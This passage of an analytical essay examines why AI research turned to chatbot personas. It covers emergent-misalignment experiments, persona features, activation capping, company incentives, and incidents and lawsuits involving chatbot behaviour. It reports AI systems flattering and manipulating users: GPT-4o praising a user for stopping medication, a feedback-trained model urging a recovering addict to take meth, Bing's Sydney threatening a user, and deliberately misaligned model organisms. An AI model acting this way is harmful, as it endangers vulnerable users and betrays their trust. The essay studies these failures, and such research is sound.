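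Wang and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written reply, they suspected that the model already had some representation of bad behavior, which training only needed to strengthen. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of one of the trained models.

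To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features (here, 2.1 million), only a few of which are active at once. They compared each feature's activity before and after the harmful training and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. Then they artificially raised and lowered these features and kept the ten that most strongly affected the model's behavior.

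The most powerful of the ten, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, is the pattern that Marks and colleagues later cited as evidence for their theory. It responds to speakers such as a war criminal and a villain in fan fiction. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the usual tests found no misalignment at that level.

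The misalignment was easy to undo. Training on about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated it, and training on a similar number of correct answers about health reduced it to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

This study is better evidence for personas than a study designed to find them would be, because the search covered every feature the autoencoder had learned. But people still had to interpret the results. Several of the ten features respond to sarcasm, and Wang and colleagues describe some of these as sarcastic personas, but sarcasm could equally be a style that many characters share.

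In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that became less active after training on bad advice. The feature whose activity fell most is normally active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. The training therefore seems to weaken the usual Assistant character as well as strengthen a worse one.

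### The Assistant Axis and open-weight models

Only OpenAI could do this work on GPT-4o, because outsiders who fine-tune the model can't see its internal activity. Open-weight models removed that restriction. By June 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues had produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining coherent. The effect had been hard to discover in open models, but they became useful for studying it once people knew what to look for. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) recommended these models to other researchers.

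In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the default character of three open-weight models. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and averaged its internal activity for each role. They did the same for its normal answers as the Assistant, then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the Assistant. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it indicates how much like the Assistant it currently is.

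The models stayed near the Assistant end during simulated conversations about coding and writing. They drifted away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B encouraged a user's growing delusions about AI consciousness. Drift did not always lead to harm, since a model that drifts can play an angel as well as a demon. But models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

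Lu and colleagues then limited the drift with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal activity at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along the axis, and τ is a chosen minimum. If the measure is above τ, the formula leaves h unchanged. If v has length one, τ is 5 and the measure is 3, the formula adds two units of v, which raises the measure to 5. Applying the formula at several layers cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to change the model's persona, without lowering the model's scores on tests of ability.

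Access influenced which models Lu and colleagues studied. They explain that their method requires access to a model's internals, so they chose from the available open-weight models and used the largest their computing budget allowed. Three of the five researchers worked at Anthropic, yet the paper has no results for Claude.

The paper's connection to emergent misalignment is less direct. It extends a 2025 method, which Evans helped develop, for finding "persona vectors", directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits. The two lines of work share people and techniques, but it's hard to say whether the Assistant Axis would have existed without Betley's discovery. Lu and colleagues also wanted to explain why chatbots sometimes behave badly with vulnerable users, a problem people could see without fine-tuning anything.

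### What access does not explain

Access to models explains well who did the work and when. The discovery came about three months after OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, and the group that made it had a grant from Open Philanthropy and free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI had access to GPT-4o's internal features and did the study of them. Studies by other groups spread once small open models were available.

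This view is much worse at explaining why these researchers studied personas. The same service and models support research on jailbreaks, hidden triggers, introspection and ordinary software engineering. In 2023 researchers had already shown that a little fine-tuning could make chat models less safe, sometimes even when the training data were harmless. They used a similar method and got a related result, but they mostly treated it as a failure of safeguards and didn't develop a theory of character from it.

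Even the discovery of emergent misalignment need not lead researchers to personas. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reproduced it in six open-weight models, using Betley's insecure code and the three sets of bad advice, and reject the persona explanation. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training data in the original model's internal activity. The retrained model tended to give more malicious answers to questions closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance rose.

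Format also mattered, since presenting the same content as code instead of advice cut the effect by about half. Researchers found a "misalignment direction" in a model trained on insecure code, but removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made that second model worse. When Li and colleagues simply told a model to be evil, distance made no difference to its answers. They conclude that fine-tuning does something fundamentally different from switching on an evil persona.

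These results are strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning replaces the Assistant with a malicious character in every conversation, but weaker evidence against the milder claim that it makes such a character more likely, especially in familiar settings. Evans had described a similar pattern to Filan in 2025, saying the insecure-code model was much more malicious on prompts that resembled its training data. Either way, Li and colleagues show that people can take up the experiment without holding the belief.

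Many other researchers built on the work of Wang and colleagues and of Turner and colleagues. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) call persona features a leading explanation of how emergent misalignment works. They found such features in four open-weight models and traced the ones that affected behavior to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) uses Wang and colleagues' definition of a persona, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measures the open models that Turner and colleagues trained. Later researchers could start with an existing definition, models and data, which made persona research easier to enter than most subjects.

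### A new belief or a publishable method?

There is evidence that the discovery changed what researchers believe about AI, and also that it gave them an experiment that was cheap, striking and easy to vary.

The best evidence that the finding changed beliefs is that it surprised researchers. Before publishing, Evans's team described the experiment to AI and safety researchers, who mostly failed to predict the result. Anyone who had fully absorbed the persona view should have thought the result at least possible, so these researchers either did not hold the view or had never worked out what it implied for fine-tuning. OpenAI later wrote that the findings support predicting what a model will learn by asking what sort of person would excel at the training task. This is a claim about what models are like, and the company said it planned to test it further.

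But the change of mind that Wang and colleagues describe is about method. They call the work "a positive update for us" on the usefulness of sparse autoencoders, and encourage others to invest in similar tools. The company's summary also welcomes the amount of follow-up work by interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models. For these researchers, emergent misalignment was a good test problem because the bad behavior was already known, easy to reproduce and easy to score. Someone could work on it for that reason without having an opinion on whether the Assistant is a character.

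Evans gave Filan a similar explanation for the paper's popularity. He said that the result was surprising and short enough to describe in a tweet, and that anyone could try it on another model because the team had put its code and data online. He contrasted this with Bing Chat's threats in 2023, which may have been a real case of unintended misalignment but which outsiders could not investigate.

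The two explanations make different, testable predictions. If researchers' beliefs changed, they should now be better at predicting the results of new experiments. One could ask those who failed to predict the original result to predict the results of unpublished fine-tuning experiments, including some where the persona view and Li's distance measure disagree, and see which they relied on. Researchers should also use the persona view where no ready-made data exist, for instance when deciding which replies to reward in ordinary post-training. If the method mattered instead, papers should cluster around the same few datasets and models, and researchers should turn to other topics when those stop producing new results, whether or not the theory has held up.

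So far, the evidence fits the method explanation somewhat better, at least for the follow-up papers. Many of them reuse Betley's insecure code, the three sets of bad advice or the models trained on them. But we'd also expect careful scientists who had changed their minds to reuse these so that their results were comparable.

Niels Warncke is a more promising example for the belief explanation. He was a lead author on the emergent misalignment paper while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and in December 2025 he was first author on the Center's public case for studying personas, which went well beyond that one experiment. The discovery very probably influenced the Center's new agenda. Only he and his colleagues could say whether it persuaded him that personas matter or that a small team could make progress on them.

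Outsiders are now losing the kind of access that made the discovery possible. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning platform to new users in May 2026. Existing customers have until January 6, 2027 to start new training jobs, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Research on emergent misalignment can continue on open-weight models. But Betley's team first saw the effect in a closed model because it was much weaker in the open ones, and outsiders will have less chance of finding similar surprises this way.

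## The view that products created the demand

Any company that sells a chatbot has to decide how the chatbot will talk to people, whether or not anyone there thinks language models simulate characters, and whether or not outsiders can run experiments on the models. On the commercial view, companies hired researchers to shape chatbots' personalities because customers were paying partly for personality, and some safety research followed because the work offered jobs and puzzles to solve.

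This explanation doesn't require anyone to have changed their mind about agency. OpenAI can pay someone to make ChatGPT less irritating whether that person expects future AI to be a maximizer or finds the question pointless. But making a chatbot pleasant isn't safety research, so people who hold this view also have to show how product work on personality led to safety research on personas.

### Personality as part of the product

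For several years OpenAI had a Model Behavior team, which shaped the personality of every model the company released from GPT-4 onward. Its roughly 14 researchers also worked on sycophancy, political bias and what the company should say about AI consciousness. In August 2025 OpenAI merged the team into its larger Post Training group. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a staff memo that personality had become a critical factor in developing the models, according to TechBriefly's summary of a TechCrunch report.

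OpenAI had just learned how much its customers cared about a model's personality. It said its new model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic than its predecessors, but users complained that it was colder. OpenAI restored GPT-4o and released an update to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". That December Sam Altman, its chief executive, declared a "code red" as competition from Google grew. According to the Associated Press (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, he told staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization, and to delay other products.

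Two OpenAI job advertisements from 2026 place personality research close to the product. The first, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, describes a Personality and Model Behavior team that studies how individual users want ChatGPT to behave. The ideal candidate is "passionate about product-driven research", and the salary goes up to $555,000 plus equity. The other, *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, is for work on agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. The person hired may study which behaviors create "trust, satisfaction, continued use, and successful outcomes", and will work closely with the teams behind ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex.

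However, that advertisement also defines personality as much more than likability. The definition includes handling disagreement honestly and taking the initiative at the right moments, and a safety researcher might describe the job similarly.

The merger of the Model Behavior team is also weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks. In 2026 OpenAI moved its safety staff into its research organization too, and Chen gave a similar reason. The Next Web reports that he argued the move would involve safety staff in decisions about a model from the start, and that critics replied that a safety team inside research is less independent. If Chen moves a group closer to model development whenever he thinks its work is important, the merger shows that personality mattered to OpenAI, but not whether it mattered for sales or for safety.

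### How a playful personality spread goblins

One product feature did lead to a finding that matters for safety. ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, and "Nerdy" used to be one of the options. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its models to play this personality, rewarding a playful, nerdy style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward unintentionally gave especially high scores to metaphors about goblins and other creatures.

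OpenAI first noticed this after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more.

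The company then found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. To find out why, researchers compared replies to the same training task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the replies with creature words higher.

The reward accounted for the goblins in Nerdy replies but not for those in other replies. OpenAI tracked the creature words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion whether or not the model had been told to be nerdy, although only the nerdy replies earned the reward. The company thinks that reusing the model's replies as training examples made the problem worse. If a rewarded reply mentions goblins and developers add it to the training data, the model learns to mention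 them more often, and some of its new replies can become training data too.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but the habit continued. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress the mentions.

This resembles emergent misalignment. Goblins are harmless, but the same kind of spread would have been serious if the reward for one personality had encouraged flattery or lying. A feature designed to please customers thus led OpenAI to learn something about safety, and the investigation also gave its researchers new tools for auditing their models.

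The episode gives the commercial view limited support. It shows how products can lead to safety findings, but OpenAI published its account in April 2026, too late to have influenced the persona research of 2025, and the account doesn't show that products led to such findings earlier. The finding also may not be about personas, because the stylistic tic OpenAI describes could have spread between settings through reused training data even if the model's character stayed the same.

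### Anthropic's case that character is alignment work

Anthropic had rejected the commercial explanation two years earlier. *Claude's Character* (2024) argues that a model's character is "in many ways a core goal of alignment", although it would be easy to see it as a product feature that makes conversations more interesting. Anthropic's reason is that a model's traits determine how it reacts to new and difficult situations and to people with different values.

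Claude 3 was the first model to get this training. Researchers wrote a list of traits, such as a willingness to disagree with views that Claude thinks are unethical or mistaken. For each trait, Claude wrote messages that a user might send, wrote several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model, which scores replies, and then used that model to train Claude. No human rated the replies, but researchers checked closely how each trait changed Claude's behavior.

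Some of Anthropic's choices about Claude's character fit poorly with a plan to keep people chatting. Anthropic considered having Claude adopt the views of whoever it was talking to and rejected this as pandering. One trait on the list is that Claude wants a warm relationship with people but also wants them to understand that it can't develop deep or lasting feelings for them. Many users found Claude 3 more engaging than its predecessors, but Anthropic says this was not the main aim and that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a flaw in a model's character.

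Anthropic and OpenAI also seem to organize the work differently. Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, lists Anthropic's Character team among its safety teams but lists no personality team among OpenAI's. Team listings are weak evidence of motive, but these suggest that the commercial view fits OpenAI better than Anthropic.

Anthropic then writes that if character training made Claude 3 more interesting to talk to, this is consistent with its view that successful alignment work will increase the value of AI models. Companies have an obvious interest in saying so. But if this view is correct, a company would train its model's character whether it cared only about safety or only about revenue, which makes its motive harder to determine.

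### When both motives recommend the same thing

Bayes' rule shows why such a case cannot reveal the motive. Let A be something a company did, C the hypothesis that it acted for commercial reasons, and S the hypothesis that it acted for safety:

P(C | A) / P(S | A) = [P(A | C) / P(A | S)] × [P(C) / P(S)]

The last ratio is the odds we gave the two motives before we learned of A. The middle ratio measures how much A should change those odds. If a company would be 90% likely to train an honest, curious assistant under either motive, the middle ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. More examples of the same kind don't help, since each one also multiplies the odds by 1.

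Decisions that one motive favors and the other discourages are more informative. Bringing back GPT-4o is an example, because fear of losing subscribers favored restoring the more sycophantic model and concern for safety weighed against it. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI made a decision in the opposite direction when it removed some sycophantic language that users said had given ChatGPT more personality. But the company had recently faced lawsuits and public anger over users' mental health crises, so it may have been protecting itself as well as its users.

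Even the rule against flattery can serve both commercial motives and concern for users. OpenAI's Model Spec opposes sycophancy because it "erodes trust", as Fortune quoted in 2025 when an update to GPT-4o broke the rule. Loss of trust is bad for sales as well as for people who rely on a chatbot's advice.

Budget cuts might make it easier to tell commercial motives from safety ones. In August 2026 OpenAI was reducing its staff before selling shares to the public. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business. If personality research is mainly commercial, it should survive such cuts better than safety research that doesn't improve the product. Comparing how many people each team lost would test this, but OpenAI would have to release the numbers.

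Most of these examples concern what companies did with their products. OpenAI could have restored GPT-4o to make money and still have studied personas for safety reasons. To explain the shift in research, we need evidence about the research that companies choose to do.

### A forecast from incentives alone

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, made a forecast that we can now check. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid funding research that companies would do anyway. They collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, using the companies' websites and a keyword search of preprint titles. They assigned each paper to the single approach that fitted it best.

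They then judged how far three incentives would lead companies to pursue each approach: a better reputation with customers and potential employees, the need to comply with regulations, and more useful models. By these measures, companies have strong incentives to train models on human feedback, which began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots far more helpful and less likely to offend. Companies have weak incentives to stop models from seeking power, since this work could make the models worse at pursuing the goals that customers give them.

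| Approach | Papers | Forecast for company research |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Stay substantial |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Stay substantial |
| Robustness | 10 | Stay substantial |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Stay substantial |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Rise somewhat |
| Honest AI | 3 | Rise somewhat |
| Safety by design | 2 | Stay low |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Rise somewhat |
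| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Stay low |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Stay low |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Rise somewhat |

None of the categories is for personas or character. Constitutional AI, the method that Anthropic adapted to train Claude's character, falls under enhancing human feedback. But the forecast about model organisms is still a good test here, because much persona research depends on them. A model organism is an AI system that researchers deliberately build to have a dangerous trait so they can study it, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. GPT-4o trained on insecure code is an example.

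Delaney and colleagues thought all three incentives discouraged this work. News that a company had built a deceptive AI could alarm the public. The results might encourage regulation, and a company that knew how its products could go wrong might be easier to sue for negligence. They also expected the findings to do little to improve products. They thought Anthropic could be an exception, since its researchers had pioneered the approach and might continue despite the company's incentives.

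The analysis left out the companies' values. All three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but it was unclear how that would affect which research topics they chose, and rising profits might make such values matter less. The omission makes the forecast more useful here because it shows what someone would have predicted from incentives alone.

The forecast was wrong about OpenAI. In June 2025 Wang and colleagues deliberately trained misaligned versions of the company's models and published the results, and in December OpenAI published further work on such models. The exception for Anthropic was justified. Arb Research's survey lists, among the company's work in 2025, a test of lie-detection methods on "a diverse suite of dishonest models". It also lists a study, co-written by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in which training on documents about cheating made models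 cheat.

The forecast was more accurate on other points. Judging by their titles, none of the 14 outputs that Arb Research lists for Google DeepMind is clearly about model organisms, and none of the outputs listed for the three companies is mainly about multi-agent safety or safety by design. Even at OpenAI and Anthropic, only a handful of outputs were about model organisms. The survey covers a single year, while the forecast was for the next few, but one year is enough to show that OpenAI found this research more attractive than the analysis implied.

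A defender of the commercial view could say that Delaney and colleagues misjudged the incentives. OpenAI sold fine-tuning, so it had reason to learn why a customer's training file might turn GPT-4o malicious. OpenAI's study also produced a way to repair a misaligned model that takes little compute. And by June 2025 Betley's team had already made the problem public, so OpenAI could no longer protect its reputation by keeping quiet, and might even improve it by explaining what had happened.

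This account of OpenAI's choice is plausible, but it gives a large role to a discovery made outside the company. Without Betley's paper, concern for reputation would still have favored silence. The account was also proposed after the event. If we can revise our list of incentives whenever a company does something unexpected, we can fit incentives to any choice, which makes them little help in predicting the next one.

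The original reasoning also had a weak point. A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, pointed out that the incentive to build model organisms depends on what a company expects to find. If misaligned models proved hard to create, that would suggest alignment is easier than people feared and weaken the case for regulation.

Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind complained in the same discussion that the data missed about half of his company's interpretability papers. One of the study's authors replied that most of the missing papers had matched neither search method. The comparisons between companies are therefore shaky, and a few missed papers on model organisms would greatly change a count as low as one.

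Interpretability, the second-largest category in the table, fits the commercial view poorly. Anthropic produced most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the papers may reflect that company's values and history more than incentives that all companies share. Interpretability researchers later supplied much of the evidence about what personas are inside a model, so persona research may be partly based on work that commercial incentives don't explain well.

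### The missing research on addictive chatbots

The commercial view should also help explain which research topics companies leave alone. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. The study collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. The language model then sorted these into eight categories. Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

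Corporate safety research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with particular risks. Their terms for risks from a model's behavior toward people included "sycophancy", "persuasive" and "addictive". They found 6 corporate papers and 16 academic ones, none of them about addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots. People had already sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, alleging that its bots were addictive by design and had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

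This is weak support for the commercial view, because the opposite result would have seemed to support it too. A company has little to gain from publishing evidence that people can't stop using its product, so the view can explain why Strauss and colleagues found so few corporate papers on persuasion and attachment. But the view also holds that companies pay for research on what makes a chatbot appealing, so it could have explained hundreds of such papers as well.

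A company driven by revenue should study what keeps users coming back but publish little about it. The published papers fit the second part of this prediction. OpenAI's advertisement for someone to study "continued use" suggests that the first part may also be true, but it doesn't show that a research program exists, and nobody outside the companies can count their unpublished studies.

The corporate gap looks less unusual when compared with universities, where researchers neglected these topics about as much although they had no chatbot to sell. The universities in the sample published more than twice as many papers overall, so the 6 corporate papers and the 16 academic ones each make up about 0.4% of their group's total. The effect of incentives is clearer in other topics. Papers on accuracy, including models' tendency to make things up, were about twice as common among corporate papers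 as among academic ones, while papers on misinformation were about a third as common. Customers want accurate answers, but they rarely pay a company to study how its product might help spread misinformation.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, found that the neglect continued after Strauss's sample ended. In their search of the leading AI conferences, only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health. They suggest several reasons besides corporate incentives: companies prioritize harms that the law already covers, addiction is harder to detect than a violent image because it develops over many conversations, and researchers prefer problems on which they can publish quickly. They also think that industry has captured academic research, with universities following topics that companies choose.

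If Chalkidis and Søgaard are right about academic capture, the commercial view could explain the universities' behavior as well. But they say that their list of reasons rests heavily on their own perception, and academics could also have neglected addiction because only companies have the records of users' conversations. To show capture, someone would need to find that university researchers tend to follow companies into a topic even when the researchers have the data to study something else.

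Strauss and colleagues make one claim directly about personas. They argue that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality before release, when it is a statistical problem that shows up once the model is in use. A company might prefer this framing because it can fix a personality in the laboratory without letting outsiders examine its product. But they blame ideology as well as commerce. They think concern with existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or its future, has led companies to see the model itself as the source of danger. We can't tell from their counts how much commerce and ideology each contributed, and none of their categories measures the personality framing.

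Delaney and colleagues expected fear of bad publicity and legal liability to keep companies from publishing work on deliberately misaligned models. The same fears would discourage papers on addictive chatbots. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic published work on misaligned models, while Strauss and colleagues found no corporate papers on addiction. Part of the difference may be legal, since a teenager's attachment to a chatbot can lead to a lawsuit, while a malicious model in a laboratory has hurt nobody. But the risk of lawsuits only explains why a company would avoid studying addiction, not why it would spend money building malicious models. Worry about existential risk explains that spending at least as well as the companies' products do.

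## The view that incidents, lawsuits and laws set the agenda

Chatbots' personalities mostly made the news when they went wrong. On this view, researchers began to treat the way chatbots behave toward users as a safety problem after a series of public failures, and continued to because of the lawsuits and laws that followed. The theory of simulated characters and the tools for testing it might have attracted little work on their own. Researchers and funding came because chatbots had hurt someone or embarrassed the companies that made them.

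If this view is right, we would expect companies to have changed their practices soon after an incident and because of it, and researchers to have taken up the problems that worried courts and legislators.

### Sydney and MechaHitler

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to testers in February 2023, when it was trying to win search users from Google. Within days the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, had threatened a student who published its confidential instructions. It had also told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft blamed long conversations and limited each one to five questions, which made the behavior rarer but didn't explain why it happened. Lu and colleagues studied much the same problem in their work on how models drift away from the Assistant persona during a conversation, but that work came three years later.

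In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X for several hours. It praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. xAI apologized and blamed a code change that had brought back old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people.

Persona researchers often mention these episodes. The 2025 paper on persona vectors cites Sydney, Grok and the sycophantic GPT-4o in its introduction. But that paper came out three weeks after Grok's posts, far too soon for them to have prompted the experiments. Researchers often write the introduction last and pick examples that readers will recognize, so an incident mentioned there is weak evidence of why they did the work. Sydney is a better candidate because it came early enough, but about two years passed between it and most of the persona research, nearly the same gap that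 counts against the changed-belief explanation.

### How a flattering GPT-4o reached the public

The GPT-4o episode of April 2025 is much better documented, because OpenAI explained what had gone wrong within about a week. Since launching the model in May 2024, the company had released five major updates focused on personality and helpfulness. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

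One of the changes in the April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to ChatGPT's replies. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply on several signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals determines what the model learns. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

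OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 with users, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. Let w be the share of the total reward that comes from users' ratings:

honest reply: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering reply: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The honest reply gets a higher reward when w is below one third. Above one third, training pushes the model toward flattery, even though the primary signal scores replies as before.

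OpenAI then had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Only the expert testers, who chat with each model before launch to see how it comes across, had doubts. Some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery.

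The company went with the numbers despite the testers' unease. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Besides complimenting users, the new model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

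### What OpenAI changed

Before the episode, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but mainly to track its progress. In the post-mortem, it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said its safety work would give more weight to people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier.

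This is the clearest documented case of an event changing a company's stated safety process. OpenAI described its old and new rules and attributed the change to a specific failure. The belief explanation has difficulty accounting for this, since nobody at OpenAI needed a new theory of agency to see that the update was a mistake. We know less about whether the company has kept its promise. A launch delayed because of a model's personality would be good evidence, but the post-mortem was written too early to report one.

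The incident probably prompted little new research at OpenAI. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance and mirroring, a chatbot's tendency to copy the user's mood and manner. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec already discouraged flattery. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that the research efforts "haven't yet become part of the deployment process", and "yet" suggests that someone had intended them to. So the rollback may have moved existing work into the release process sooner and given it more authority.

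Researchers outside OpenAI also knew about the problem. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published a study of sycophancy in language models in October 2023. In late 2024 another group trained models on simulated user feedback and found that the models learned to manipulate people. One model told Pedro, a fictional taxi driver trying to give up methamphetamine, to take a small hit to get through the week. The cause OpenAI identified in May 2025 was close to one this group had already demonstrated.

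Testing for sycophancy also differs from studying personas, because a company can count how often a model endorses a bad idea without asking what kind of character would do so. But OpenAI did describe the failure as one of personality. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said the update was meant to improve the model's default personality and promised that users would be able to choose among several. One of the personalities it later offered, Nerdy, led ChatGPT to mention goblins often.

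### The lawsuits

The first prominent lawsuit came six months before the GPT-4o update. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had formed a deep attachment to one of its bots. She alleged that the company had failed to prevent an inappropriate relationship or to respond adequately when he talked about harming himself. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle her case and four others on terms that were not public at the time (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, CNN).

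By then Character.AI had barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its bots. The company went bankrupt in October 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions both the lawsuits and the company's trouble earning money.

OpenAI became the main target after the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager, in 2025. His parents sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods. Seven more suits followed in California in early November. In December the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her. That month 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys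 general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in separate complaints, using the same lawyers and many identical passages. Florida had sued in June, and courts in California are handling many of the private cases together. No court has established the states' allegations. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says the states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent.

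These suits make a model's character a legal question and give companies a reason to learn how to control it. But they don't favor the persona framing over older worries about AI. The states also complain about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes against their users' intentions. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, a demand that a theorist who thought of AI as a maximizer might have made in the 2010s.

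Delaney and colleagues expected fear of liability to discourage some research, and these suits give companies reason for that fear. The states cite warnings from whistleblowers and others inside OpenAI as evidence that the company should have known about the dangers, and they use its admissions about rogue agents against it.

### What the companion laws require

New York and California passed the first American laws with special duties for companion chatbots, which simulate a human relationship. China then wrote rules for a similar class of services, and the two American states have since passed stricter laws for minors.

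| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Disclosure, crisis and time limits | Limits on the chatbot's character |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | In force since November 5, 2025 | Tell users at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a human; have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | None |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; publish a suicide protocol; remind known minors to take breaks; report yearly from July 2027 | No sexually explicit images for known minors and no urging them into sexual conduct |
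| China's measures on human-like interaction | In force since July 15, 2026 | Tell users they are talking to an AI; intervene when a life is at risk; remind users who seem addicted how long they have been chatting | No excessive catering to users, emotional manipulation or encouragement of dependency; no virtual partners or family members for minors |
| California's Adam's Law | Signed September 10, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with most duties from July 1 | Assess risks to children; limit their use to two hours a day by default; give parents controls | Reasonable measures to stop disproportionate flattery, claims of sentience and simulated romance with children |
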